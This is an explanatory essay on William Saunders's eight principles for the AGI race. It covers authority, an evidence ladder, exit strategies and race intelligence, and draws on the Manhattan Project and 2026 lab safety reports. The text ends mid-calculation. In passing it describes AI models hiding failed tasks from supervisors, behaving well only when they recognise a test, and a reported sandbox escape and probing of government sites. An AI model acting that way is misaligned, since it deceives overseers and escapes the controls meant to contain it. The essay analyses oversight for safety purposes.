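# William Saunders's "Principles for the AGI Race"

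## The post and its case for fixed principles

William Saunders's *Principles for the AGI Race*, published on 30 August 2024, sets out eight rules for people and institutions racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most things a human can. Saunders had worked on safety research at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and resigned six months before the essay came out. He posted it on his Substack newsletter and crossposted it to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

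Saunders worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on the Alignment team, which became the Superalignment team. The team's goal was to prepare for the possibility that OpenAI would build AGI and then systems smarter than most humans. Nobody yet knows how to control a system that is smarter than its supervisors, and Saunders recalls people casually estimating that such systems were a few years away.

Saunders describes his work at OpenAI on LessWrong, where he posts as William_S. He began with scalable oversight, research on ways to supervise AI systems whose output people cannot fully check on their own. His team developed critiques, a technique in which language models spot mistakes in other language models. He then moved to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and turned an idea of Nick Cammarata's into a method that uses a language model to explain features (internal patterns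 that a model responds to) in language models. After that he managed a team of four that released the transformer debugger, an open-source tool. He resigned on 15 February 2024, uneasy about OpenAI's leadership and decision-making.

In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Saunders sketched a way to train a model to criticise proposed actions, giving it a reward of 1 if a human who reads the critique is unhappy with the action's likely outcome, and 0 otherwise. He noted that the model might learn to write persuasive critiques of any action, including good ones. Human supervision is a weak check if supervisors can be persuaded of anything, and the 2024 essay starts from a similar worry about the people building AGI, who are at risk of being talked into things by their colleagues, their employers and themselves.

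The eight principles fall into three groups. Saunders calls a decision "high-risk" if there are reasonable arguments that some option carries a risk of disaster or worse, including human extinction.

| Group | Principle |
|---|---|
| High-risk decisions | 1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority for your decisions that circumstances allow. |
| | 2. Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. |
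| Racing | 3. Have an exit strategy. |
| | 4. Keep accurate knowledge of where your rivals stand. |
| | 5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing. |
| | 6. Seriously attempt alternatives to racing. |
| Accountability and conscience | 7. Do not give power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account. |
| | 8. Notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles. |

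### The physicist in the 1940s

While at OpenAI, Saunders would sometimes imagine having been a nuclear physicist during the Second World War. The Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, recruited scientists who feared Hitler would get the weapon first. Saunders thinks many of the people now drawn to effective altruism would have joined, and that he might have too. In the nightmare version, he watches the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, knowing he had a small share in it. He would like to think he would have resigned, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did, or signed Leo Szilárd's petition on the bomb's use.

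Saunders draws his argument for principles from this daydream. People could plausibly defend both joining the project and dropping the bomb as accepting a lesser horror to prevent a greater one. Having a plausible argument of this kind is therefore weak evidence that an action is right, at least for someone in that position.

Saunders gives two reasons why such an argument can mislead. First, your model of the world may be wrong. The physicist, for example, may wrongly believe that Germany is close to a bomb. Second, your thinking may be corrupted by bias, by the unnoticed influence of people around you, or by deliberate manipulation. Thinking harder helps somewhat with the first problem but much less with the second, because you would be relying on the same corrupted thinking.

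Even with honest thinking, the chance of a mistake can swamp the result. In another comment Saunders pointed readers to *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on risk assessments that go wrong because of an error in the theory, the model or the calculation. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the calculation is flawed, and if it is flawed the real risk is one in a hundred. The overall risk is then

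0.999 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.001 × 1/100 ≈ 11/1,000,000

which is eleven times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Saunders's guess is that mistakes of method alone will leave any safety case for an AI system (a structured argument that the system will not cause unacceptable harm) with a significant chance of being significantly wrong.

Saunders therefore prefers principles that apply in many possible worlds, "including worlds in which you are wrong". He wants them to limit the damage if people are mistaken, and to help people gather the right information and tell whether racing is the best path or "a hubristic self-delusion".

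Rules can also be wrong, and the people who write them have biases. The advantage of rules must be that they can be written early and checked by other people. A scientist can write down the conditions for quitting before there is a career, a team and a nearly finished machine to lose, and can show those conditions to somebody with nothing at stake. Some of the eight principles benefit from this more than others. A written exit strategy and a review by outsiders would both restrain a person whose judgement had slipped. Principle 5 would restrain that person much less, because it relies on their own estimate of how bad a rival's victory would be, which is easy to inflate.

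The post draws on one historical case, the Manhattan Project. A reader on the EA Forum praised Saunders for looking for principles that would have worked across a broad range of cases, and suggested adding others. Saunders alludes to some in the Alignment Forum comments, where he mocks several arguments for drastic action: that a napkin calculation shows a rival could build a robot army, that some country surely has weapons of mass destruction, that a blip on the radar means we must launch our missiles now, and that bombing Japanese civilians was justified because an invasion would have killed more of them.

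However, these examples are all cases in which Saunders thinks people acted, or would act, too readily, and it is easy to find a rule that would have prevented a mistake once the mistake is known. A fairer test would include a race that somebody did need to win. Suppose Germany had been a year from the bomb in 1943. The principles seem to pass this test, because they would have allowed the race to continue. A physicist who followed them would have checked the intelligence, found the danger real, looked for other ways to stop it and, if there were none, kept working. But checking and negotiating would have taken time, which is scarce in a close race.

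### Two errors, and the fear of acting

Saunders designed the rules to prevent two errors, the first of which is a bad high-risk decision. The historical example is Trinity, the first nuclear test, which some scientists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders predicts that AI companies will face several such decisions as their systems become more capable, each time taking the risk that the newest system has become truly dangerous.

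The argument depends a good deal on there being a series of these decisions. If twenty releases each carried a one per cent chance of disaster (again an invented figure), the chance of getting through all twenty would be 0.99 to the twentieth power, or about 82 per cent. Somebody judging each release separately, rather than by a rule that covers the whole series, might find one per cent tolerable every time and so accept an 18 per cent chance of disaster that nobody would have agreed to in advance.

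The other error is racing unnecessarily to develop a dangerous technology. Saunders writes that if he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to build the bomb. More generally, he wants to help develop dangerous technology only "if there is truly no better way".

Both depend on Saunders fearing the harms of action more than the harms of inaction, an attitude he thinks appropriate when a failure would be unrecoverable. That seems right when waiting keeps the choice open. A company that holds back a model for a year can still release it afterwards, but it cannot undo a catastrophe the model has caused.

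But waiting can be irreversible too. A physicist in 1942 who believed Germany was ahead faced a choice between two unrecoverable failures, a world with an American bomb and a world in which only Hitler had one. Someone at an American AI company today may likewise expect an authoritarian rival to get AGI first and never give up the power that comes with it. That person can fully accept Saunders's premise that irreversible mistakes are the worst kind and still keep racing, because the premise doesn't settle which of two irreversible mistakes to risk.

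It is also not always clear which option counts as inaction. Once a large project is running, the work continues unless someone decides to stop it. For a scientist at Los Alamos in early 1945, stopping was the drastic step that took courage and needed an explanation. Someone who simply feared to act would have kept working. Saunders plainly uses "action" to mean building and releasing dangerous things. The premise makes sense on that reading, but it then depends on a judgement about where the danger comes from, which is often what people disagree about.

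The premise is easier to defend as a burden of proof. Whoever wants to take the dangerous step has to show that holding back would also be irreversible, and that the danger of holding back is real. Principles 4, 5 and 6 add that people must find out how close the rival is, how bad its victory would be, and whether anything short of racing would work. This would have mattered in the physicist's case. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the start, but Saunders thinks people could possibly have discovered sooner that Hitler was not close to having one.

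### Rules, or humility about one's own judgement

Act consequentialism means choosing each time the action that you think will have the best consequences. A rule consequentialist instead follows the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences, even when breaking one looks better. Saunders says only that his approach matches rule consequentialism more than pure act consequentialism, so he hasn't committed to a full moral theory.

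One commenter on LessWrong liked all eight principles, especially 3 to 7, but thought they didn't need rule consequentialism. The commenter derived them instead from act consequentialism "with adequate epistemic humility", meaning a proper sense of how likely one is to be wrong. The commenter argued that people are bad at reaching correct conclusions about complex problems they have never met before, such as AGI, and cited as evidence that many very capable and devoted people had worked on how to handle AGI without reaching consensus. Anyone who feels sure enough to decide unilaterally is therefore probably overconfident, and acting on one person's best guess is likely to end in disaster. Someone who cares only about consequences and knows this will want to check the facts and bring in people with other expertise before acting.

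The two justifications agree on much of what the principles require, such as finding out what your rivals are doing and trying to negotiate with them. They differ when a person feels certain. On the commenter's version, a principle binds you only as far as you doubt yourself, so an executive who has become convinced that the new model is safe, or that the rival is a month behind, has less reason to keep to it. Yet Saunders worries most about that executive. Someone under the influence of a group doesn't feel influenced. A rule adopted beforehand still applies to people who have stopped doubting themselves, provided they keep it or others hold them to it.

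Saunders's version has its own difficulty because it depends on imagining that everyone adopts the rule. The world would very likely be safer if every AI company refused to race until it had tried the alternatives, but if only the most careful companies refuse, the lead may pass to the least careful, and the rule could do harm. The commenter's version avoids this problem because an act consequentialist takes other people's behaviour as it is. Saunders partly conceded the point in the comments, writing that acting on principles always depends on pragmatic considerations, such as how much power you have. He still thought it somewhat blameworthy not to think about the questions at all.

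That concession makes the principles less fixed than they first appear, and so does their wording. Principle 1 calls for authority as broad as possible "under the circumstances", and Principle 2 depends on which risks are "significant". A determined person could read either phrase loosely, so a lot depends on who interprets them. But without such phrases, the rules would forbid things that almost everyone thinks reasonable, so rules that a working lab might adopt probably have to be this loose.

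### Reception

LessWrong readers voted for the essay more than they commented on it. By September 2025, William_S's post had 247 points from readers' votes and 17 comments. Only three other LessWrong posts from August 2024 scored higher, and one of those drew more than four times as many comments. On the EA Forum, the post had 81 points and four comments, including an automated summary, in both July 2025 and February 2026.

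LessWrong also runs a yearly review, in which members pick older posts that have lasted. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that members nominated 671 of 4,826 posts. Of these, 196 had at least one review and a positive vote total, and the site chose its best fifty from that group. Saunders's essay had no review listed beside it in 2026, so it was very probably not one of the fifty. It may still have been among the 671, since a post needed only two positive votes to reach the discussion stage, according to *Are we full of bullshit?*, the site's call for nominations.

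Raemon, a LessWrong commenter, was sad that there wasn't more discussion of the post, and thought the principles were less obvious than they might look and worth hashing out further. Raemon guessed that people who agreed had nothing to add and people who disagreed weren't interested in engaging. Raemon's other guess, which is more troubling for Saunders's proposal, was that anyone able to raise enough money to run a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) may already be the sort of person who wouldn't aspire to principles like these.

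If that is right, an appeal to the heads of such companies won't achieve much. But Saunders was also writing for their employees, for researchers deciding where to work, and for the public. He argues that people who will never take part in a high-risk decision can still work out beforehand how they want it made, so that those who do take part at least know what everyone else wants.

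## Who may decide, and on what evidence

The first two principles apply to every high-risk decision, whether or not there is a rival. Principle 1 covers who takes part in the decision, and Principle 2 covers how good the evidence must be before anyone goes ahead.

### Principle 1: authority

Saunders gives the example of the Manhattan Project. Most of the US Congress didn't know that it existed or what it was for. He accepts that governments sometimes need secrets, but he thinks keeping one from the legislature requires an extremely strong justification. He says he doesn't know the history well enough to say what else the project's leaders could have done. Still, he thinks that if they seriously doubted Congress would approve of the project, they should have told Congress about it.

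Ideally, Saunders would involve more people than Congress. When a risk faces the whole world, he would like people outside the United States to have a say, and he would like someone to measure public opinion. A government can hardly represent its citizens' views on a question they have never had the chance to debate.

At some point, involving more people in a decision is no longer worthwhile, because consultation takes time, information may leak to enemies, and there may be no realistic process more legitimate than the existing one. The worry about leaks needs the most care, because almost anyone with a secret can appeal to it. Saunders says it should not automatically override other considerations. People who invoke it should have a specific threat in mind, supported by current intelligence. The Manhattan Project faced a real threat, but its secrecy kept information from Congress more effectively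 than from the Soviet Union, which had spies such as Klaus Fuchs inside Los Alamos.

A company can also consult outsiders while keeping its secrets. Saunders points out that people can ask about hypothetical situations before they arise. For example, a company could ask legislators now what they would want done about a model that can design a dangerous virus, without revealing whether it has one.

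Where broad consultation is impossible, Saunders wants at least some people without a conflict of interest to take part, so that the decision doesn't rest only with those who have vast amounts of money or power at stake. He also distrusts the judgement of people who have spent years building something and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. So a company's own safety team can't serve as the independent voice, however sincere its members are. One of his complaints about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous capabilities, was that nobody had made clear what part outsiders would play.

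The LessWrong commenter Raemon wanted Principle 1 to be true but wasn't sure it was. Raemon quoted an essay by Oliver Habryka of the LessWrong team, who argues that the larger the group you answer to, the simpler the ethics you can act on. A large audience can hold you only to the values that nearly all its members share, and those may be cruder than your own. Habryka also says that when an organisation tries to answer to "the public", misunderstandings lead it to say less, which causes more misunderstanding, until only the public relations department speaks. Habryka would rather have a small, trusted group examine an organisation closely while a wider audience can see how the group does it, as with auditors or a nonprofit's board. The group mustn't be too small or too like-minded, or it will miss things.

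Saunders conceded that this part of the post was "pretty under-defined" and perhaps too idealistic. He still wanted to ask whether you are trying at all, even cautiously, to answer to more people. That is a much weaker demand, which a company could meet by hiring one auditor. The objection applies less to the minimum, which involves only a handful of disinterested people. But Habryka's solution doesn't specify who chooses the small group, and if a company picks people it trusts, they may well be people inclined to trust the company.

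Another LessWrong reader would have focused on transparency instead of authority. This reader expected natural mechanisms to prevent the biggest problems if the public knew how capable the systems were, how whistleblowing worked, and how the company had decided that a model was safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar case in more detail. Outside scientists could suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees do from going faster, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently. At present they know too little to take part. Publishing the evidence would let them form their own views, and would show which evaluators do good work and which are too friendly.

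Transparency is easier to ask for than shared authority, and it avoids having to decide who represents the public. But it leaves the decision with the company, which can explain a risk fully, hear that almost everyone objects, and go ahead. Transparency restrains the company only if somebody else, such as a regulator, a court or its own staff, can act on what they learn.

### Principle 2: evidence

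Principle 2 forbids actions that impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Someone must first assess the risk as thoroughly as possible. If it isn't negligible, Saunders sees no moral justification for taking it without a benefit of matching size. The case for going ahead then needs at least four things:

- a discussion of the costs and risks that fall on the rest of society;
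- similar rigour about costs and about benefits;
- a significant margin of benefit over cost, to allow for mistakes in the calculation;
- a review by independent parties, who check for bias.

Saunders also ranks the kinds of evidence that such a case might contain, from best to worst.

| Rung | Evidence about the danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | A mathematical proof that the risks are impossible |
| 2 | A solid theory of the technology that allows precise estimates of risk |
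| 3 | A safety case that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing and perhaps with proofs of some relevant properties |
| 4 | Extensive testing that tries to bring out dangerous capabilities and fails |
| 5 | Demonstrations that the system can be dangerous, where the developers understand why and have a deep fix that prevents all similar problems |
| 6 | Demonstrations that the system can be dangerous, where the developers have patched only that specific behaviour |
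| 7 | An argument for safety in which independent reviewers find significant holes |
| 8 | An argument for safety that no independent reviewer has examined |
| 9 | "Vibes", meaning guesswork after limited use of the system |

Saunders thinks the top rung is out of reach for AI because nobody knows how to specify the risks mathematically. Better theorem-proving wouldn't solve this, since there would still be no statement to prove. He expects the second rung to be out of reach too, although nuclear physics can sometimes reach it.

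Patching comes sixth, and Saunders calls it "unacceptably perilous" where the risk is catastrophic. Developers who don't understand a problem don't know how many similar ones the system has. Suppose a model hides a failed task from its supervisors during a test, and the developers train it until it stops doing so in that test. They may have removed a general tendency to hide failures, or only the one example they knew how to find. In the second case they are worse informed than before, because the test no longer reveals the problem.

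The ladder's weak point is the fourth rung, a failure to find danger. This is evidence of safety only if the search would have found the danger, and a capable model may recognise a test and behave well during it. A developer who has found a dangerous behaviour and traced its cause may understand the system better than one whose tests all found no danger, even though Saunders ranks the second developer's evidence higher.

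Ideally a safety case would show that the risk was acceptably low however useful the system was. Saunders fears that nobody will understand AI systems, or the world, well enough for that, so he falls back on a "safety-benefits analysis". This weighs the remaining risk against the benefits, including scientific and economic progress and the use of AI to reduce other risks, to decide whether to deploy the system or do more safety work first. This makes the principle usable but gives a developer more room to argue. Economic benefits are large, familiar and fairly easy to quantify, while the chance of losing control of a new system is none of these, so the principle depends heavily on its demand for equal rigour on both sides. Saunders also warns that if nobody else develops good frameworks for these analyses, companies will write their own to justify what they already want to do.

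### How large a margin?

Saunders originally suggested that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, but that ten times might be, if you were confident that your estimates weren't off by a factor of ten. A LessWrong commenter thought that requiring a tenfold margin would cripple even responsible developers, but might still be a good policy. The commenter's first example was that AI companies don't reliably protect their algorithmic secrets, so their ordinary work does great harm if a reckless rival steals those secrets. To meet the tenfold margin, a company might need to spend so much on security that it could no longer compete.

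The other example has numbers. A US government project estimates that its current plans carry an 8 per cent chance of AI takeover. A Chinese project, which takes almost no precautions, carries a 50 per cent chance. If the benefit of going ahead is avoiding the Chinese risk, the ratio of benefit to cost is

50 / 8 = 6.25

which is less than ten. The US project must stop, and the world is left with the more dangerous one. The US project would pass only if its own risk were 5 per cent or less.

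The example assumes that the American project replaces the Chinese one. If the Chinese project continues and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one takeover is 1 − 0.92 × 0.50, or 54 per cent, which is higher than the 50 per cent if the Americans had stopped. The example also assumes that the Chinese project will succeed if the Americans stop. If the chance of that is only one in three, the avoided risk falls to about 17 per cent and the ratio to about two. Finally, the example considers only going ahead or stopping, although a few months' delay might reduce the 8 per cent risk to 5.

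The commenter did assume that the estimates come from third parties with access to both projects and no conflict of interest. It is hard to imagine China and the United States both allowing this. But if they did, the objection would be strong, because the margin is meant to absorb errors and careful outsiders make fewer. Going ahead would be the worse choice only if the US estimate were more than six times too low. So the example works well against a fixed ratio, but as an argument for any actual race, it depends on facts that somebody would have to check.

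Saunders dropped the tenfold margin for percentages of existential risk. He called margins "sort of a crutch" and suggested asking instead for something like a 95 per cent chance that the action is net positive, after allowing for your own bias. He was still suspicious of any case where the two sides exactly balance and the conclusion is to ship.

The new test needs careful wording because it can be read in two ways. If it requires a 95 per cent chance that things turn out well, the US project still fails, since even its own estimate puts the chance of takeover at 8 per cent. If it requires being 95 per cent sure that going ahead is the better bet, the project may pass. The second reading fits Saunders's concession better, but it could allow a gamble that would be catastrophic to lose, because one can still be 95 per cent sure that such a gamble is worth taking.

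A different commenter proposed dropping the number and asking how large and diverse a group of disinterested people had thought carefully about the decision, and how much they agreed. This commenter would be fairly happy for the US project to proceed if the safety case were public and most machine-learning researchers worldwide had reviewed it and judged the risk small, given certain precautions, but would still want to try for a deal with China first. If only company employees and about ten advisers with security clearances had studied the case, or if large, serious groups still disagreed, the commenter would start to wonder, "are we the baddies?" The person who gave the 8 per cent example found this reasonable, but added that any such rule must work despite public debate that is "sometimes very insane".

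This makes the second principle depend on the first. If nobody can calculate the risk reliably, agreement among independent people is the best available sign that the evidence is good.

### The test case of Trinity

Some scientists feared that the Trinity test could start a chain reaction in the air. The bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei react, and the heat from those reactions would make more nuclei react. The reaction could spread only if the hot air gained energy from it faster than it lost energy as radiation.

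Saunders could accept the Trinity test because he believed calculations had ruled out igniting the atmosphere "beyond reasonable doubt". He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker. He isn't sure where the limit should have been, but thinks a 1 in 1000 chance of doom was probably too high. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to 2.3 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. If the test had to save ten times as many lives as it put at risk in expectation, it would have had to save 23 million.

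An 8 per cent risk is eighty times larger than the one Saunders would have refused at Trinity, but the alternatives differ. Cancelling Trinity would have removed the risk of igniting the atmosphere, whereas stopping the US project in the commenter's example leaves a 50 per cent risk in place. The physicist Arthur Compton refused to make that kind of comparison. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his view that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

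A reader on the EA Forum corrected Saunders's history. Enrico Fermi and others kept checking the calculations until the day of the test, which the reader took as a sign that they weren't satisfied. The reader also quoted the end of the scientists' written report, which called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

Three Manhattan Project scientists wrote that report in 1946, after the test. As Inside Science recounts, they found that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely at any temperature, because the air would always lose more energy than it gained. They had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they used pessimistic assumptions, and the losses still exceeded the gains. They did mention a remote chance that some more complicated form of burning could sustain itself.

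Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, remembered more certainty than this. In a 1991 interview quoted by a Physics Forums user called undefined314, he said that the work of Emil Konopinski and a colleague "put the question really at rest". Bethe was speaking more than four decades later, but his memory is compatible with Fermi's checking, since people might well recheck a calculation they believe when an error would kill everyone. The physicists probably had good grounds for confidence, though "beyond reasonable doubt" is a little too strong.

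The Trinity scientists' method is hard to apply to AI. A physicist who doesn't know a reaction rate can put in the worst plausible value and see whether the answer changes. Nobody knows the worst plausible value for a model's hidden goals, or has an equation to put it in. The scientists also followed Principle 2 much better than Principle 1, since the people building the bomb judged its risk themselves, and almost nobody outside the project knew the question existed.

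### Where AI companies stand on the ladder

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, attempts the kind of case Saunders wanted. Its chapter on misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) rests on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that unnoticed, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists limitations, including that models may know they are in a test more often than Anthropic believes. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It adds that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, which provide evidence from the fourth rung, have saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to show their limits.

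Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the misalignment chapter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". That puts the argument on about the seventh rung, even though the reviewers accepted its conclusion. Limited capability will also stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve.

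The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact passages, but redacted nothing. In an earlier outside review, in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI automating research. METR later did a second review to account for expected changes.

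By November METR had much more access, but readers could check far less of its work. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. That is at least a specific threat, as Principle 1 requires, and METR was free to say that material had been redacted. But outside scientists still have to take METR's word for much of the result.

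OpenAI has adopted the language of the third rung. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its guidelines also cover investigations of misalignment incidents, which developers would need in order to understand a fault rather than only patch it.

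OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards in use. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models keep testing the containment, and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Saunders's ladder ranks evidence about whether a system is dangerous, so it has no obvious place for containment, which is meant to limit the harm if the system is dangerous. A good safety case could include both such evidence and containment. It would reach the third rung only once the wider scientific community had examined and broadly accepted it, and it belongs on the eighth until outsiders have looked at it.

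OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside groups, including METR, that will work on-site under rules covering conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised embedded evaluators similar access and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects that comparison. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its reviews have not been flattering. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.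 Saunders wanted disinterested people to take part in the decision itself, and an evaluator who can only inspect and report does less than that.

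## What counts as racing, and when to stop

Principles 3 to 6 apply only to people who are racing, and Saunders gives the word a particular meaning. You are racing when you justify an action by saying that it is better for the world if you win than if someone else does. He spells this out with two parties, Alice and Bob, and an Action X that Alice is considering:

- Action X would be bad, judged by its consequences for everyone except Alice.
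- Alice believes that Action X gives her a greater chance of winning, either by reaching a fixed goal before Bob or by benefiting in some more general way.
- She believes that her winning would be better for the world than Bob's.
- She believes that the better chance of winning outweighs the harm.

The definition requires the harm to be real, but Alice is racing even if all her beliefs are false. The physicists who feared a German bomb were therefore racing, even though Germany never came close to building one.

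Alice can also be racing without making Bob go any faster. An AI company might argue that its rivals will go as fast as they can whatever it does. If that is true, it removes one of the harms of racing, but the company's own haste can still be dangerous.

Suppose you work at a Western lab such as Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, and you think the world would be better off, other things equal, if AGI development in general went more slowly. Saunders concludes that your employer is in a race. Since you already accept that going faster is bad for other people, your work needs some further justification, and the usual one is that a worse company or country would otherwise win.

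A company may move fast to make money, or because its leaders think faster progress is better for everyone. Strictly speaking, such a company isn't racing, but an employee who stays there because a rival would be worse is using the same argument that racers use.

The conclusion does fit Anthropic. In September, its chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that other companies feel pressure to match, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is what Alice believes about Bob.

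### Principle 3: an exit strategy

Saunders thinks that if you race, you should write down the conditions under which you would stop, and have a plan for stopping. The conditions should at least cover your lead becoming big enough that you don't need to go faster, and you or your rival changing so that your winning is no longer so much better than theirs.

Saunders doesn't expect an AI lab to shut down, and he thinks that wouldn't help. He thinks a lab could realistically move its effort from making models more intelligent to building products and making models of a fixed capability more reliable.

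But reliability and capability are hard to separate. A model that gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time (an invented figure) completes a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes the task about 90 per cent of the time. The model can now do long jobs that it used to fail, even though nobody has made it cleverer at any single step. A lab would therefore need to say which improvements it was giving up.

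Joseph Rotblat is the model for this principle. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once he was convinced that Germany would not get the bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the project tested its first bomb about ten weeks later.

A reader of Saunders's EA Forum post thought it very poor that so little changed when Germany surrendered, and suggested requiring a special meeting whenever one of the conditions that justify a race disappears. One advantage over relying on people like Rotblat is that nobody has to be brave enough to raise the question.

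Such a meeting might well have voted to continue, since the war with Japan was not over. But people would have had to say openly that the purpose had changed from getting a bomb before Hitler to using one on a country that was nowhere near having its own, and some might have refused to continue. The meeting would also have needed outsiders, for the reasons behind Principle 1.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a stopping condition. As Semafor describes it, if the company's AI reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to *The Voluntary Brake*, a newsletter article, the company replaced it with safety roadmaps, regular risk reports, and commitments that depend more on what rival labs are doing.

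Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections may set the pace. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

That could well be true, but it was just as foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise. The old trigger depended on how dangerous Anthropic's own models were, whereas Saunders's conditions depend on the state of the race, so the company could have added a condition about rivals without giving up its promise to stop. Removing that promise fails Principle 3. It also shows that a written condition constrains a company very little if the company can delete it when it becomes burdensome. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

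OpenAI showed that a frontier lab can stop, at least briefly, when it paused training of its latest models in late September 2026. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also paused frontier training earlier in the summer, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it.

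The September pause meets the practical half of Principle 3, because OpenAI had a way to stop and used it. But the pause was a response to accidents and had nothing to do with whether the race was still necessary. The company's confidence in its safeguards is also a condition that only the company can check.

### Principle 4: race intelligence

Saunders warns against racing "your own shadow", meaning racing because you think the race is close without having checked. For a race with China, he wants people to track actual datacentre construction, using the best public data or the intelligence services, even if this takes real effort. He rejects relying on vague fears about China or back-of-the-envelope estimates of how fast it could build datacentres.

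A rival can also be close behind without being able to overtake. Suppose Bob learns everything he knows by copying Alice, six months late. If Alice sprints, Bob speeds up too and stays six months behind, so sprinting gains her nothing. If she slows down, he gets closer, but he can't pass her because he runs out of things to copy.

Real rivals rarely just copy. Copying takes fewer resources than original research, so Bob can put the resources he saves into his own research, which may let him overtake Alice. He could also steal her model.

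This matters for the dispute about distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Distillation might be the main reason Chinese models are as close to American models as they are, or only one of several.

Anyone who gives Chinese progress as a reason to race should know whether copying American models is the main reason Chinese labs are close behind. If it is, they are less likely to overtake than their closeness suggests, and the United States could protect its lead by making its models harder to copy. If copying is only one of several reasons, Chinese labs could keep making progress without American models.

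One way to find out is to restrict copying and see whether Chinese progress slows. StanislavKrym (2026) shared Amodei's November essay on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter there, RogerDearnaley, thought Anthropic and OpenAI had already made distillation much harder and Chinese companies were starting to fall behind, but he gave no measurements. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, recounts that Amodei has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". If a crackdown worked, it would preserve a lead without anyone in America having to go faster.

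People also disagree about how big the lead is. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters in September that America was leading China "by a lot" and gave this as a reason for not "putting on brakes". Under Principle 3, a big lead is a reason to slow down, and someone who speeds up whether or not the race is close would not stop at any size of lead.

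Saunders thought in 2024 that benchmarks of released models showed a fairly close race among Western labs. Benchmarks are a poorer guide when companies hold models back. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September on safety grounds, and Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Both decisions may be good for safety, but they make it harder for rivals to know where they stand, and a company that can't tell how advanced its rivals' models are may assume they are ahead.

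### Principle 5: how bad would losing be?

To decide whether to race, you need to know whether a rival could win, how much worse its victory would be, and how much danger racing would add.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers, which are not Saunders's. Racing raises your chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, but haste adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe whoever wins. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, if you win without haste, and *r* + *d* the risk if your rival does. The total risks are

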